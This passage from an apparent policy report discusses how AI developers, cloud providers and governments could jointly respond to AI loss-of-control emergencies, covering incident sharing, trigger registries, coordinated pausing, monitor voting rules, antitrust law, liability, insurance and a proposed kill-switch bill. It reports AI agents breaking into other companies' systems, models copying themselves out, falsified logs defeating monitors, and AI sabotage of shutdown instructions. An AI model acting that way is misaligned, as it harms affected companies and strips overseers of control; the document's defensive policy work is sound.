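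Rivalry can also discourage companies from sharing the records of an incident, because those records can reveal their most valuable secrets. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running mainly on an unreleased model, and their logs could show competitors what it can do. OpenAI guards such information closely. It fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say they had been pushing for more cooperation on safety across the industry.

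Whoever is right, employees who remember the firings may hesitate to call another laboratory without permission, even in an emergency. Anthropic also tells its employees not to discuss model architectures, even with the outside evaluators who work inside the company. Companies could make urgent calls easier by naming in advance a few people who may share technical traces with outsiders without asking first.

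Embarrassment is harder to separate from these motives. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents, including the one at RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public. When the RubyGems news broke in September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which gave them more to lose from bad publicity. But being found out later can be more embarrassing than admitting an incident early, and the outside researchers who exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents have made discovery more likely.

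Some secrecy is also sensible. Publishing a flaw before the vendor has fixed it helps other attackers, and naming the owner of a suspicious server may wrongly accuse another victim. Companies therefore have reason to share privately first, which requires a channel they trust.

A sharing centre could make this easier by comparing fingerprints of evidence instead of the evidence itself. Each company would put any stolen credential it had found through a one-way function, which turns it into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back. If two companies submitted the same string, the centre would know that both had found the same credential and could put them in touch. Neither would have to show anyone its logs before then.

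In the July incident, fingerprints of credentials alone would have saved no time, because OpenAI did not find the stolen credentials until 20 July. But OpenAI could have registered its own servers' addresses in advance, and a match would then have appeared as soon as Hugging Face submitted the address it had found. Fingerprints hide addresses less well than credentials, since anyone who holds a fingerprint can test it against a list of likely addresses. Still, letting a trusted centre learn a server's address would harm a company much less than handing over the logs of an unreleased model.

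## Plans and triggers agreed in advance

Companies that know they face the same incident still have to decide how to respond. They can make much of that decision in advance by agreeing on a trigger, which is an observable condition that starts an emergency step, and on who takes the step.

The leading AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have their own triggers. Each has published a safety policy that requires stronger safeguards for a model once it reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, but the policy governs only what the company does with its own models. Mengesha points out that the policies lack triggers for mixed or ambiguous cases, such as a model that copies itself out of a company but then fails to improve itself. He found one rule that depends on other companies, but it loosens precautions. Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer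 passes the same threshold without them.

### A registry of emergency plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run in three stages:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of emergency scenarios and the harm each could do.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan states the threshold at which the filer would act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside.
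3. The registry compares the plans, scores them, and looks for gaps and overlaps. Drills and real incidents then show which scenarios need rewriting.

Every plan would have a standard format and a time stamp, which would make it harder for a company to promise something vague and reinterpret it later. The scenarios could be widely available, but only the authority and the relevant companies would see the plans, because an attacker who read them would learn which triggers to avoid.

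Comparing plans could reveal problems that no single plan shows. For example, a cloud provider might plan to suspend a tenant only after the model's developer confirms that the model has escaped, while the developer plans to confirm an escape only after the provider has suspended the tenant and preserved its machines. Each would wait for the other, and neither would act. Similarly, if 20 owners each promise to shut down only after 15 others have done so, all 20 will stay online. Someone reading the plans side by side could find these deadlocks in minutes and replace the conflicting conditions with a shared trigger, such as a public alert.

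The registry would also help with the assurance problem, because owners who have read one another's plans have more reason to expect the others to act. It could also estimate how many owners must act in each scenario, which would help because groups in threshold experiments cooperated much better when they knew the threshold.

Several incentives would back the promises. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to publicly funded compute or the right to bid for government contracts, while those with weak plans would face more audits and higher capital requirements. Companies could also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. But most of these incentives depend on the plan itself, so they could reward good writing rather than readiness to act. Unannounced drills would be a better test of that readiness.

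Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, or treat filing a plan as sufficient preparation. The panel could choose scenarios that are too narrow to include the next emergency or too broad to prepare for. Companies might lobby to shorten the list of threats, and officials might lengthen it to extend their own powers. Managers also have reasons to avoid clear triggers, because vague ones give them more freedom and more bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

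He thinks an imperfect registry soon would be better than a perfect one later. A first version would need only some scenarios, a few willing companies, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary emergency. It could start in one country or among a few companies. A registry seems practical for the five American companies that own 71% of AI compute, but small clouds and private owners would have little reason to file.

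### Pausing when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more specific plan in 2023, called coordinated pausing, for the developers of the most advanced models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its five steps:

1. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, pauses work on similar models, and withholds related research.
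3. Other developers receive a notice and pause their work on similar models too.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions, which differ in what would make a developer pause. The last column gives Felstead's view of the risk under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

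| Version | Why a developer would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with other developers | High |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells all of them when a model fails | Lower, but still substantial |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

The idea has since moved from academic papers to company statements. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a shared, verified pause and said a credible one needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, this could mean that a model able to do X must pass alignment tests Y and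 Z before its developer continues. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. But in November, Anthropic delayed its next model alone, without a shared trigger.

Coordinated pausing would do little to stop an AI system that is already spreading. It applies to developers, who probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and it mainly stops them from creating or releasing more dangerous models. Owners could still borrow two of its features for an emergency plan. They could let one company's finding trigger everyone's response, and they could agree on the conditions for restarting before anyone stops.

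### Preparing for loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. The report warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

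This warning makes compute owners important, but the report's main recommendations give them no specific task in containment. The recommendations mention compute only as something governments should track in their efforts to improve awareness and share information. Tracking would help responders find the owners they need to call, but it would not help those owners know what to do once called.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a playbook that sorts losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt:

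- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Clearer categories are meant to keep officials from "crying wolf" over minor events. Joint emergency action matters most in the middle category, since one owner can often handle a deviation and nobody can respond after extinction. But the categories describe how an event turns out, which owners would not know in its first hour. A trigger would have to use early signs, such as the same unauthorised program appearing at two cloud companies.

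Most of the playbook's practical advice is about prevention. It recommends giving an AI system only the resources and permissions its task requires. Cloud providers could apply the same principle by limiting how many chips a new account can rent, or by keeping test machines off the internet unless a tenant shows it needs access. Stix and colleagues also call for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans".

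O'Brien and colleagues describe in more detail how a single company could make such a plan easy to carry out. It would set thresholds, name the people who may decide, and have a dedicated security team that typically works around the clock. It would also reserve the right in its customer contracts to restrict a model in an emergency. Their advice is for developers, but cloud providers could add the same clause to their tenant contracts. A manager could then isolate a tenant's machines without first asking whether the company would owe the tenant money.

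### Who may pull the trigger

A joint plan also has to settle whose alarm counts. Suppose five organisations monitor AI systems: a developer, two cloud providers, an independent evaluator and a government agency. When a suspicious event is harmless, each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. When it is a real emergency, each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many must agree before the joint response starts:

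| Monitors that must agree | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 | Less than 0.0001% | 67% |

Suppose five monitors make errors independently, each with a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real emergency. If any one of them can trigger the response, the probability of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The probability that all five miss a real emergency is 0.2^5, or 0.03%.

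The 23% chance of a false alarm is an example of the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the group will take that step too often, even if all its members mean well, because the member who most overestimates the step's value decides for the rest. The problem grows with the size of the group, and with 20 such monitors the chance would be 64%.

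If every monitor must agree before a response starts, any one of them can block it by mistake. The best rule depends on how common real emergencies are and how much harm false alarms and missed emergencies do. Suppose one suspicious event in 100 is a real emergency. If any single monitor can trigger the response, about 96% of responses will be false alarms. If two must agree, about 69% will be, and if three must agree, about 11%.

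Compared with requiring two monitors to agree, letting a single monitor decide catches an extra 0.64% of real emergencies but adds false alarms in 20.4% of harmless events. Since harmless events are 99 times as common, the single-monitor rule is better only if a missed emergency is more than about 3,150 times as harmful as a false alarm (99 × 20.4 / 0.64). By the same method, requiring two monitors is better than requiring three if a missed emergency is more than about 41 times as harmful.

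Owners could therefore use different rules for different steps. One alarm might be enough to start closer monitoring, two to isolate suspicious machines, and three to shut down a data centre. The unilateralist's curse also applies to restarting, because a single owner can restart too early. A good plan might let two monitors start the isolation but require four to agree before ending it.

These figures change if the monitors share data. Suppose all five read the same activity log, and an attacker falsifies it in 10% of real emergencies. Each monitor still misses 20% of emergencies overall, but they often miss the same ones. The single-monitor rule then misses about 10% of emergencies, more than 300 times as many as before, and the three-monitor rule misses about 11%. The choice of voting rule barely affects how many emergencies are missed, because all five monitors fail together when the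 log is falsified.

Shared data can also cause false alarms. If a fault in the log makes all five monitors raise an alarm in 2% of harmless events, the false-alarm rate under the three-monitor rule rises from 0.12% to about 2%, even if each monitor's rate stays at 5%. Owners should check where each monitor gets its evidence before counting its alarm toward the three. Electricity use, network traffic and the model's own logs come from different systems, so an attacker would find it harder to falsify all three.

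But monitors with different evidence may notice an incident at different times. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion several days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. A plan that required both companies to notice the problem independently would have delayed the response until OpenAI's alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm should therefore be able to send the others its evidence and require a quick answer.

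### When a joint stop could break competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, which means they do not consider any justification. A joint promise by AI developers to stop work could look like an agreement to limit output.

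In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a safety argument for a pause might therefore fail even under the rule of reason, although a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks. He also notes that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for breaking it, help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

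AI companies already risk being sued for coordinating. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Private customers can sue even when the government has no objection, and a company that loses may have to pay three times the damages.

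A short emergency shutdown would probably carry less risk than a pause in development. It would respond to a specific danger, last for hours or days, and leave each company free to set its own prices and release dates. Many of the steps also don't require an agreement between competitors. A cloud provider that suspends a dangerous tenant under its own contract is acting alone, even if other providers do the same after seeing the same public warning.

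The risk would grow if the shutdown lasted for weeks or harmed one competitor more than others. If SpaceX and Anthropic's other compute providers agreed to cut off Anthropic's models, for example, Anthropic might suspect them of using the emergency to weaken a competitor. The providers could answer that suspicion more easily if they had evidence that an outsider could check and a fixed date for reviewing the decision.

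Several existing arrangements offer partial protection:

| Arrangement | What it protects | Main limit in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Sharing signs of a cyber threat, and helping others to investigate or reduce it | Does not clearly cover an agreement to stop services |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, through the rule of reason and lower damages | Excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a service |
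| Advance opinion from the Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission | Gives companies an idea of whether the agency would object | Often takes months and does not prevent private lawsuits |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Actions taken to develop or carry out an approved agreement | The government must approve it first |

The cybersecurity law would fit the exchange of evidence that OpenAI and Hugging Face needed in July. But Congress wrote it to expire in September 2025, so its protection lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The research law is less useful because it protects joint ventures only if they have a contract, and Just Security notes that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving AI research.

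The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks most promising for a joint shutdown. Under section 708, the President or a delegate must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" (vLex). Companies can then make a voluntary agreement and adopt plans of action, which document how to carry it out. The original law gave sweeping immunity for anything the President requested under such an agreement (White & Case, 2020), but the Justice Department describes today's protection as a limited antitrust defence.

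The Justice Department recently used this law to approve agreements that let American companies work together on supplying nuclear fuel. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said voluntary agreements would let munitions suppliers "essentially collude" to solve production problems, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Both cases aim to increase supply, so using the law to stop services would be new. Still, cloud companies could ask to adopt a plan under which each isolates certain machines within an hour of a public alert. Slow approval would matter less because it would come before the emergency. The agreement would remain voluntary, though, and would not protect companies from competition law in other countries.

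Experts disagree about whether AI companies need more protection than this. Most of the antitrust specialists asked about agreements to slow AI development in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a new exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. OpenAI has said it needs no waiver for its current safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

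Guidance would probably be enough for exchanging evidence and running drills, but a binding promise to shut down together needs firmer protection because guidance cannot stop private lawsuits. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control and cyber or biological threats. It has become part of the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The exemption as reported would help companies learn that they face the same emergency, but it would not cover an agreement to shut anything down.

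### What companies had promised by late 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, AI companies made several joint commitments. None of the three described here requires them to act together in an emergency.

In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, launched an alliance whose members include Microsoft and SpaceX. It is looking at how to deal with AI that acts on its own and how companies can defend themselves, according to the television station KATC. Both subjects are relevant, but neither comes with a trigger or deadline. The draft rules for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, from a coalition that also includes Nvidia, do set deadlines, but only for reporting and repairs.

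In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for a "collective response" to AI-driven cyberattacks. They asked governments to coordinate cyber defence and share intelligence, and asked leading developers to provide funding, training and responsible access to their models. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports that the letter specifies no amounts of money. Better defences could make an emergency less likely, but a cloud company could follow the letter fully without shutting down its machines during one.

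The White House accord of 29 September is more detailed. Six companies signed it: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection for each company:

- internal controls that monitor models and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
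- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three.

Each of the four layers operates within a single company. They could make an emergency less likely and help a developer recognise its own part in one sooner. But the accord does not oblige a company to answer another company's call, let alone shut anything down. It is also not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

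Much of the world's AI compute also belongs to companies that did not sign. Of the five largest American owners, only Google and Meta signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Oracle did not sign either. An emergency plan limited to the six signatories would therefore leave out the three largest cloud providers other than Google.

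The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could start by using those meetings to choose a trigger, set a time limit for responding and schedule a first drill. Before making a binding promise to shut down together, they would need to bring in Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle and ask the government for antitrust protection.

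## Compensation and liability

Even with an agreed plan and a clear trigger, an owner may still be better off if it stays online while the others shut down. A payment can change that. Since an owner acts on its own only if s × L > c (its effect on the chance of disaster, times its loss from one, exceeds its cost of acting), the payment has to be at least

P = c − s × L

With L = 10c and s = 2%, P is 0.8c. If a 100-megawatt data centre shuts down for a day, c is roughly $6.5 million, so its owner would need about $5 million.

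The owners could raise this money themselves. Suppose each of 20 owners pays 0.9c into a fund, whether or not it later shuts down, and the fund pays 0.9c to each owner that does. If all 20 shut down, they get their money back and each gains 3c (4c from the lower chance of disaster, minus c). If one owner stayed online while the rest shut down, it would gain only 2.9c, because it would lose its contribution.

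The main instruments differ in who pays and when:

| Instrument | Who pays, and when | Proof of compliance | Status for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | A government or fund, after the shutdown | Billing and power records | An idea |
| Bond | The owner deposits money in advance and loses it by failing to act | Logs compared with the agreed trigger | Proposed |
| Mutual fund | Members, through regular premiums | The fund's own inspections | Proposed for disaster losses |
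| Conditional contract | The organiser, if too few owners sign | Signatures, then the same records as for a bond | Laboratory tests of the general idea |
| Provider liability | The cloud provider, after a judgment or settlement | Evidence in court | General law applies; specific rules proposed |
| Shared residual liability | Other AI companies, once the responsible one cannot pay | Court findings and a risk formula | Proposed |
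| Compulsory insurance | Owners pay premiums; the insurer pays claims | Audits and monitoring | Proposed; some voluntary cover exists |

### Paying owners to stop

A government is a natural source for an indemnity, because most of the people a shutdown protects own no compute. But it would struggle to work out the minimum payment. Only the owner has a rough idea of what it would lose in a disaster, and it has a reason to understate that loss, because a smaller L means a larger payment. In the example, paying all of c would cost a quarter more than the minimum, but c is much easier to measure. O'Brien and colleagues note that cloud providers bill customers by the chip-hour, so a government could set a rate per chip-hour in advance and pay it for each hour that an owner's chips were off.

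Billing records would show that paying customers' jobs had stopped, but not that a copy of an AI system running without an account had stopped, so whoever pays compensation would also need electricity readings or inspections. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill to require shutdown capabilities and authorise emergency orders, includes such checks through audits, telemetry and site visits. It would fine companies that defy an order, but it offers those that comply neither compensation nor immunity from their customers' claims. Immunity would cost the government no money, but the customers would then bear the loss.

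Compensation could cost much less where owners hold back only because they fear acting alone. With L = 10c, an owner that would lose 9c from a useless shutdown should shut down only if it is more than 50% sure that the others will too. If a fund promised to cover that loss whenever the joint response failed, the owner should act even if it thought success unlikely. The fund would pay nothing if everyone shut down, but if one owner out of 20 stayed online, it would owe the other 19 a total of 171c, possibly in the middle of a disaster.

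Paying owners to stop may make them less careful about prevention, which economists call moral hazard. A cloud company that gets its lost revenue back has less reason to check who rents its machines. The payer can limit this problem by holding back a deductible. Under the formula, an owner with s × L = 0.2c will still act if it has to bear a tenth of the cost itself. The payer could also refuse payment to an owner whose own model or carelessness caused the emergency, though that owner might then delay admitting its part. Paying the owner for the shutdown and recovering the money later would avoid the delay.

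### Bonds and contracts that need enough signatures

A bond, which Mengesha suggests for his registry of emergency plans, gives the owner the same incentive without anyone having to pay the owner. The bond would have to be larger than the missing 0.8c, because some failures would go unnoticed. If inspectors caught half of them, the bond would have to exceed 1.6c, or about $10 million for a one-day shutdown of the 100-megawatt data centre. Someone other than the owner should also write the trigger, because an owner that would lose money when the trigger is met has a reason to choose one that will never be met.

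Owners may refuse to post bonds unless their competitors do. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, studied this kind of reluctance using the example of a town that needs a flood dike. The mayor can announce that work will begin only if everyone agrees to help. A single refusal then stops the project, so residents can't free ride and don't risk wasting their effort. But a resident who expects someone to refuse has no reason to go to the town hall to agree, so everyone may stay home.

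In Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, an organiser sets a minimum number of signatures. If at least that many people sign, each signer pays a set price and the organiser provides the public good. If fewer sign, the organiser pays each signer a bonus.

For 20 compute owners, the contract could be a promise to shut down on a shared trigger, binding only if all 20 sign. If any owner refuses, the organiser pays each signer a bonus of 0.1c. An owner gains 3c by signing if it expects the other 19 to sign, and 0.1c if it expects someone to refuse. Signing is the better choice in both cases, and if every owner sees this, they all sign and the organiser never pays the bonus.

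One stubborn or badly informed owner could still block the contract. Lowering K to 15 would remove that danger but allow free riding again. Fifteen owners would sign and gain 2c each, while the other five would gain 3c each. Choosing the terms is also harder when the organiser doesn't know how much each owner values the result. In one of Tabarrok's examples with many participants, the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time. The online essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts usually can't raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who all value a good above some minimum. This objection is weaker for the five largest owners, whose identities and approximate stakes are known.

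Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that the economists Cason and Zubrickas tested the idea in an experiment and found that it increased the provision of public goods. Participants in such an experiment contribute money, which an organiser can collect at once. A compute owner instead promises to act later, and would still be 0.8c better off breaking that promise when the trigger fires. A contract among owners would therefore need bonds, and it would also need antitrust protection.

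### Making cloud providers liable

Liability can replace the payment by making it more expensive to stay online. Suppose an owner that ignores an alert must pay damages, D, if a disaster follows, and the chance of disaster is 40% if none of the 20 owners shuts down. If an owner expects no others to shut down, D needs to be only 2c, because 40% of 2c covers the 0.8c shortfall. If it expects the other 19 to shut down, it expects only a 2% chance of disaster from staying online, so D has to be 40c. Moderate damages would therefore persuade many owners to shut down, but not all. With D = 8c, about 15 of the 20 would do so.

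If owners had to pay after any disaster, even one they had tried to stop, D would have to be 40c in every case, because shutting down would reduce an owner's chance of paying by only two percentage points. Whether a court takes owners' responses into account therefore strongly affects their incentive to act.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposes making cloud providers liable so that they check the agents on their hardware and switch off machines that rogue agents are using. It concedes that this would achieve little if the agents could fool or bypass the monitoring. A provider that had to pay for every harm it missed, but not for the losses of tenants it cut off by mistake, would probably cut off too many tenants. A narrower duty to isolate particular machines within an hour of an official alert would need less monitoring, and a breach would be easier to prove in court.

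The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would exempt companies that only supply computing or hosting, although other laws could still apply to them. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for disasters such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that releases an open-weight model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes that the model causes within five years.

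This gives developers a strong reason to prevent disasters, but it puts no pressure on the companies best able to stop downloaded copies. The institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would authorise joint liability across the AI value chain. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes making whoever runs a model liable. Under that rule, Google would be liable for an open-weight model it ran itself, but a tenant would be liable for one it ran on rented machines.

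For now, American courts would mostly apply general tort law, the law of compensation for harm, as Ramakrishnan explains in a defence of its rule against negligence. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a provider that ignored a clear warning would be easier to sue than one that never received it. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) describes open questions about how courts would treat autonomous agents, after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems. California, though, already limits the defences available in AI cases. Lawyers disagree about whether companies should be strictly liable or liable only for negligence, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

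Protection from lawsuits can also serve as a reward. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding developers from liability for customers' misuse if they obtain certification from a government-authorised private body. Certifiers could require emergency drills and withdraw the certificate from a company that ignored an alert. But protection that was too broad would remove the pressure liability puts on companies to be careful.

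### When the damage is more than one company can pay

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) compares possible AI disasters to Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He proposes that when a frontier AI company cannot pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier companies should cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky that company was, estimated from figures such as its compute and AI revenue.

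Suppose a disaster costs $100 billion and the responsible company can pay $40 billion. A competitor with a quarter of the remaining industry's measured risk would owe $15 billion of the $60 billion shortfall. Lowering the chance of that disaster by two percentage points would save the competitor an expected $300 million, which is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue. Friedman expects companies to respond by monitoring one another and sharing safety tools.

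Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay anything. If a company were still reckless, the remaining cost would at least fall on competitors, who can put pressure on it, instead of on the public. But each company's share would not depend on whether it had helped during the emergency. Charging companies more if they ignored an alert would give them a stronger reason to act. The plan would also have to include cloud companies, which Friedman leaves out unless they develop frontier AI themselves.

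### Insurers as monitors and paymasters

Insurance can collect money before a disaster. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system modeled on nuclear power, in which developers must carry insurance and are alone liable, up to a fixed limit, for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), commercial insurers cover about the first $500 million of an American nuclear accident, the industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both.

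For AI, they suggest a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the companies it covers. It would have an unusually strong interest in a joint response. If it bore the losses of all 20 owners in the example, each shutdown would save it 4c, so it could pay the owner c in full and still be 3c better off. An insurer that covered only five of them would save c and just break even after the same payment. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also favours a single specialised insurer for the largest developers, but because he thinks it would do the most to prevent disasters.

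Insurance also creates moral hazard. An owner with full cover loses nothing in a disaster, so the payment it needs rises from 0.8c to c. Insurers respond with deductibles, inspections and the threat of refusing claims, and they could make cover conditional on obeying an alert. Trout and colleagues expect cloud providers to supply much of the monitoring data, such as which tools a customer's agents use and how often safety filters block them. Insurers could also copy the 24-hour hotlines in cyber insurance, which connect policyholders to specialists the insurer has already approved.

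There is some evidence that such help reduces losses. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with almost 250% across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

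Trout estimates that commercial insurers probably could not cover more than about $20 billion for one company. In 2025 he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but that smaller developers might not be able to. Existing policies may cover minor accidents involving AI agents, sometimes without mentioning AI, but insurers are adding exclusions. Policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves catastrophic AI risk largely uninsured.

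For larger losses, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge companies premiums based on their risk. The premiums would give companies a reason to be careful even if a disaster were too large for anyone to pay for. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil instead proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller harms that reveal a risk of larger ones, while the company can still pay. Courts and juries would then have to estimate how closely the smaller harm was connected to the larger risk.

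### Slow courts and hidden evidence

A lawsuit can take years, while an owner may have only hours to decide how to respond to an emergency. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would give victims six years from discovering an injury just to file a claim. The prospect of a distant judgment can still influence a company that expects to survive, particularly if its lawyers have helped write the emergency plan. Bonds and insurance premiums influence a company sooner. Catastrophe bonds could also speed up payouts, because investors put the money in a trust in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurs, but they are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

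Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to hide what they know. Trout and colleagues point to cyber insurance, where companies have hidden investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, anonymous reporting of others, and changes to the rules on what companies must hand over in court. Insurers could also refuse to settle a major claim until they receive a full technical report.

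Strict liability gives companies less reason to hide their mistakes, because victims don't have to prove fault. But if owners must pay regardless of how they responded, they also have less reason to shut down their machines. One compromise would be to make each owner strictly liable only for harm its machines do more than an hour after a public alert. A court would then need to know when the alert went out and when the machines stopped, but not whether anyone had been careless.

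## Government orders to shut down or cut power

A government can issue a shutdown order, which legally requires owners to limit or stop an AI system or the machines running it. This is more direct than a lawsuit over an ignored alert, which can take years, or a bond, which binds only the owners who agreed to post one. An owner that has to shut down anyway gains nothing by waiting for others to go first. If the order is public, every owner also knows that the others have received it. Competitors that stop because the law requires it don't need an agreement among themselves, so they run little antitrust risk.

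An order needs five things to work in an emergency:

- a legal trigger that tells officials when they may act
- addressees who can actually stop the machines
- technical means of stopping them
- a way to check that they have stopped
- an appeal process that corrects mistakes without delaying the response.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with all five. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It would give the authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

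Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. They would mostly do this in software, because a powerful AI system runs across many machines and has "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its features or moving its customers to an earlier version.

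If the Secretary determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order "the covered entity at issue" to take proportionate action. The company would then have to preserve the model's parameters and activity records, warn operators and users, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which officials would then check. The bill requires the company to take these steps "as soon as practicable" but sets no limit in hours.

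The duty to warn users makes sense for users such as hospitals. But if a user is the attacker, or the AI system can read the company's email, a warning could give the attacker or the system time to move. The bill requires warnings only "to the extent practicable", which might let a company send them after the shutdown. The bill would be safer if it explicitly allowed this.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not say whether that court could suspend the order while it considered the case. It also does not say when an order ends, so owners would have no agreed condition for restarting.

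### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
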